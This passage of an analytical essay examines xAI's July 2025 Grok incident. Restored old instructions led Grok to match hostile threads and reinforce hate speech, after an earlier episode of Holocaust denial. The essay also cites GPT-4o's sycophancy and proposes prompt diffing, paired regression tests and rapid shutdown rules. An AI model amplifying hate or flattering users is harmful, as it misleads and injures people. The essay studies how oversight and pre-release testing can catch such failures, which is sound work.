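xAI's explanation appears at length in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025). At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, the company updated some code that runs before Grok receives a post. The update accidentally brought back old instructions that xAI had stopped using. One told Grok that it was not afraid to offend people who are politically correct, another to reflect the tone and context of the post, and a third to reply like a human and keep the exchange engaging. Together, according to xAI, they made Grok put engaging the user above its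 core values and reinforce any hate speech already in the thread. The update stayed live for 16 hours, about as long as Tay's first appearance on Twitter.

The mechanism is plausible, and xAI says it identified the responsible lines by experiment. But its explanation omits the instruction about politically incorrect claims, which xAI had publicly added over the weekend of 4 July, as Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, and others have noted. Either change could have contributed, and xAI has not published a test that separates them. xAI acted as though the public instruction mattered, since it temporarily withdrew that instruction, according to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers*. On 11 July it gave Grok different instructions, and on 15 July it brought back a version that allowed politically incorrect answers. xAI therefore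 made at least four changes to Grok in under two weeks, and after each one, earlier test results no longer described the system.

xAI had already had a warning. After an update on 14 May 2025, Grok had engaged in Holocaust denial. xAI blamed an unauthorised modification and promised checks to ensure that nobody could change Grok's prompts without review. In Senator Hickenlooper's office's *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (2025), lawmakers asked what those checks were and whether testing before the May and July updates had shown any signs of trouble. If xAI's account of July is correct, a review of edits to the prompt could have missed the problem entirely, because a change in other code restored the old text.

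A simple automated check before each update would have caught it. A program can assemble the full text the model will receive, including every standing instruction, and compare it with the version the company last approved. If the two differ, the program blocks the update until somebody has tested the new text. The tests also have to resemble the conditions in which people use the chatbot. An employee who opens a private window starts with an empty conversation, while Grok joined threads that already contained extremist posts. xAI would have needed to replay such threads to see the effect of telling Grok to match their tone.

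The developer doesn't have to repeat the whole staff trial after every change. It can send the same stored messages to the old and new versions and look only at those where the verdicts differ. Suppose it uses 10,000 messages, many of them hostile, and the new version fails on 12 that the old one handled well but succeeds on 2 where the old one failed. If the versions were equally safe, each of these 14 differences would be equally likely to go either way, and there would be about a 0.6 per cent chance of at least 12 going against the new version. The developer should therefore hold the update, even though the overall failure rate has risen by only 0.1 percentage points.

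The company has to run this comparison on the finished combination. OpenAI had tested many of the adjustments in its GPT-4o update separately, and each looked beneficial. Its early assessment was that together they may have caused the sycophancy by weakening the reward signal that had held it in check. So a company that has approved a new system prompt and a new filter separately can't assume that it has approved the combination.

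Some faults will still get through, so the company also needs to stop them quickly. xAI noticed Grok's bad replies on the morning of 8 July, but the shutdown came 16 hours after the update, at about 3 p.m. Pacific time, so Grok kept posting for at least three hours after the problem was noticed. A rule that let the engineer on duty switch off public replies after the first confirmed case, and investigate afterwards, would have saved most of that time. Six weeks later, xAI (2025) cited Grok's presence on X as an example of evaluating a model in the real world and reducing risks in real time. The company's June 2026 framework commits it to a full assessment of its most capable models at least once a year, with smaller evaluations possible at certain trigger points (xAI, 2026). Given how often Grok's instructions changed in July 2025, nearly all the protection would have to come from the smaller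 evaluations.

### Rules on outside access before release

Riedl's complaint that AI had no release standards is now only partly true. In the United States, an executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to the most capable models up to 30 days before release. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) explains that the order disclaims any licensing requirement, but that companies have had less choice in practice. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. In early November The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework, so outsiders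 can't tell whether its tests cover hateful replies.

Since 2 August 2026, the European Union's AI Act has allowed the European Commission to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the market, and fine their developers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as The Next Web reported that month. The Act does not require developers to get the Commission's approval before they launch. In either place, a company with a modest chatbot could therefore open it to the public after a staff trial that found no problems, without any outsider having tested it.
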